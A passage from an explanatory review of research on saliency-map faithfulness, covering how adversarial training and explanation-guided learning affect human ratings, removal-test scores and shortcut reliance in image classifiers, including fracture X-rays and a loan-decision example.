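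The example of the 10,000 faint coordinates shows what such a test can miss. Suppose the averaging classifier gives a typical picture a score of 0.03. Moving the picture a distance of 6 against the uniform gradient lowers every coordinate by 0.06, and the score drops to −0.03. Moving it the same distance against the map of exact contributions shrinks every coordinate by 6 per cent, and the score drops only to 0.0282. EvalAttAI would therefore rate the gradient's featureless grey map far above the map that correctly divides up the score.

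Applying the test to an adversarially trained network would be even stranger, because that training is meant to keep the network's answer the same when the image moves along the gradient. The better the training works, the less faithful the gradient would appear.

### What viewers prefer

Few studies have both asked people to judge robust networks' maps and tested whether the maps are faithful. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) did both. Its raters were 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who saw gradient maps for ten clothing images from Fashion-MNIST and ten images from CIFAR-10. Each image had maps from three networks: an ordinary one, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an extra block that blurs its early internal activations. The students were not told which network each map came from. They rated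 from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether it made them trust the classification.

| | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information (1–5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| ROAD, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| ROAD, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
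| ROAD, ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

ROAD is the removal test that fills gaps with noisy averages. Its score here is the average drop in the network's output as the top-ranked pixels are removed, so higher is better. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the students did not rate any of its images.

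The ratings rose by about a point with adversarial training, while the ROAD scores for the same gradient method barely changed. On Fashion-MNIST, which supplied half the rated images, that method's score fell slightly. Integrated gradients gained more, from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, but also fell on Fashion-MNIST, from 0.32 to 0.31. Adversarial training may therefore make the maps somewhat more faithful, but any gain is far smaller and less consistent than the gain in ratings.

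Even the small differences are hard to interpret. If a network is more sensitive to missing pixels, its output will drop more when pixels are removed, however good its map is. Comparing each map with a random order of pixels on the same network would help to separate this sensitivity from the quality of the map.

The trust ratings are more worrying than the ROAD scores, because students trusted classifications more when the map came from a network that makes roughly twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. That network does better on attacked CIFAR-10 images, classifying 54.3 per cent correctly against the ordinary network's 4.8 per cent, but a saliency map contains no information about either figure. The students commented mostly on how the maps looked, calling the ordinary network's maps "too noisy" and the adversarially trained network's maps "sharper but incomplete".

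Adversarial training also worsened output stability. This measure, from Agarwal and colleagues, divides the change in a map by the change in the network's outputs, so lower values are better. For the gradient, it rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette. Blurring the activations reversed more than half of the increase on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette, but almost none of it on CIFAR-10.

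Bhusal and colleagues take this to mean that explanations can fluctuate while the prediction hardly changes. But when they added random noise to the images instead, the adversarially trained networks had the more stable maps. Both results would follow if adversarial training stabilized the outputs even more than the maps, so these figures alone do not show that the maps became less accurate.

### Training a network to give sensible maps

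If networks with plausible maps also behaved well, developers could train for plausible maps directly. Explanation-guided learning attempts this by adding a training loss term that compares the network's attribution map with a region a person has marked. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested whether such training changes what the network relies on.

They pasted pictures of clothing onto CIFAR-10 photographs and added a shortcut that matched the correct label in up to 95 per cent of training images. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. Reliance on shortcuts is a different weakness from adversarial brittleness. A coloured square is easy to see and survives small changes to the pixels, so an adversarially trained network could depend on it completely.

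Two of the training terms act on the map. One of them penalises attribution outside the garment,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Inv}} = \big\|\, \xi(x) \odot (1 - E) \,\big\|_1$$

where $\xi$ is the normalised gradient map, $E$ is 1 on the garment and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The other rewards similarity between $\xi$ and $E$. A third term leaves the map alone and trains the network on extra copies of the images with everything except the garment blanked out.

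The terms that act on the map increased the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer matched the label. Training on the blanked-out copies improved that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks on pictures of the garment alone and the shortcut alone. Training on the blanked-out copies produced the clearest shift towards the garment, mainly when the shortcut was a square or a background, which blanking can remove. Blanking doesn't remove a tint, because the tint also colours the garment.

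Plausibility improved mostly for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, with weaker and less consistent gains for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Nourelahi and colleagues found a similar difference after adversarial training. Here the difference arose because the training loss acted on the gradient itself.

Dembinsky and colleagues found that faithfulness scores can fall even when maps become more plausible and the network relies less on a shortcut. Their removal test compares deleting the highest-ranked pixels first with deleting the lowest-ranked first. They combined all their training terms on images in which a corner square matched the label 95 per cent of the time. The network became more accurate without the shortcut and relied more on the garment, and its maps concentrated on the garment, but the maps' faithfulness scores fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had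 shifted towards the garment more than the network's behaviour had. The untreated network's maps could score well because they marked the square, which that network used.

### X-rays and data that people do not look at

A plausible map might do the most good or harm in medical imaging. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) adapted five robust ImageNet networks and an ordinary one to detect fractures in X-rays, retraining only the last layer of each. Orthopaedic surgeons marked 69 X-rays to show the regions they considered critical for diagnosis. The researchers then counted how many of the marked points fell among each map's brightest pixels.

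The brightest 15 per cent of the ordinary network's gradient map covered 25.8 per cent of the marked points. For the robust networks, coverage ranged from 40.5 to 62.7 per cent. A random map would cover about 15 per cent, and the ordinary network's integrated gradients covered only 10.6 per cent. The network that best withstood attacks also had the highest coverage, although the others did not rank in exactly the same order on both measures.

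Najafi and colleagues conclude that robustness encourages a network to attend to the relevant anatomy. Their measure cannot establish this, because it compares the maps with surgeons' markings rather than with what the networks used. The ordinary network may have used the fracture even though its gradient highlighted other regions, as happened with the digits in BlockMNIST. The networks also differed in architecture, and the ordinary one was less accurate even on unaltered X-rays, at 93.5 per cent against 97.6 to 99.2 per cent for the others. A more direct test would be to hide the marked fracture and see which networks change their answers, provided the researchers also hid healthy regions of the same size for comparison.

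The medical results of Nielsen and colleagues are less encouraging because the robust networks had no consistent advantage, but the study used noise-trained and Bayesian networks and a test that favours gradients. Neither study shows that seeing a robust network's map helps a doctor tell when the network is wrong.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from pictures, which may be a favourable case. People barely notice small changes to pixels, so training a network to ignore such changes pushes it towards patterns people can see. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025), a position paper that reviews conflicts between desirable properties of AI systems, reports that in other kinds of data, robust features do not match the patterns people perceive. Adversarial training on such data can make a model's behaviour harder to explain and its explanations less faithful, according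 to studies the paper cites.

This could happen with loan applications. Suppose a lender must refuse anyone under 18. The rule is easy to understand but very brittle, because changing the applicant's age from 17 to 18 reverses the answer. A classifier trained to keep its answer when the age changes by a year cannot follow the rule for applicants near the limit. It would have to ignore the difference between 17 and 18, or guess from other columns such as income and length of credit history. A faithful explanation of its decisions would then make less sense than one for the brittle classifier.
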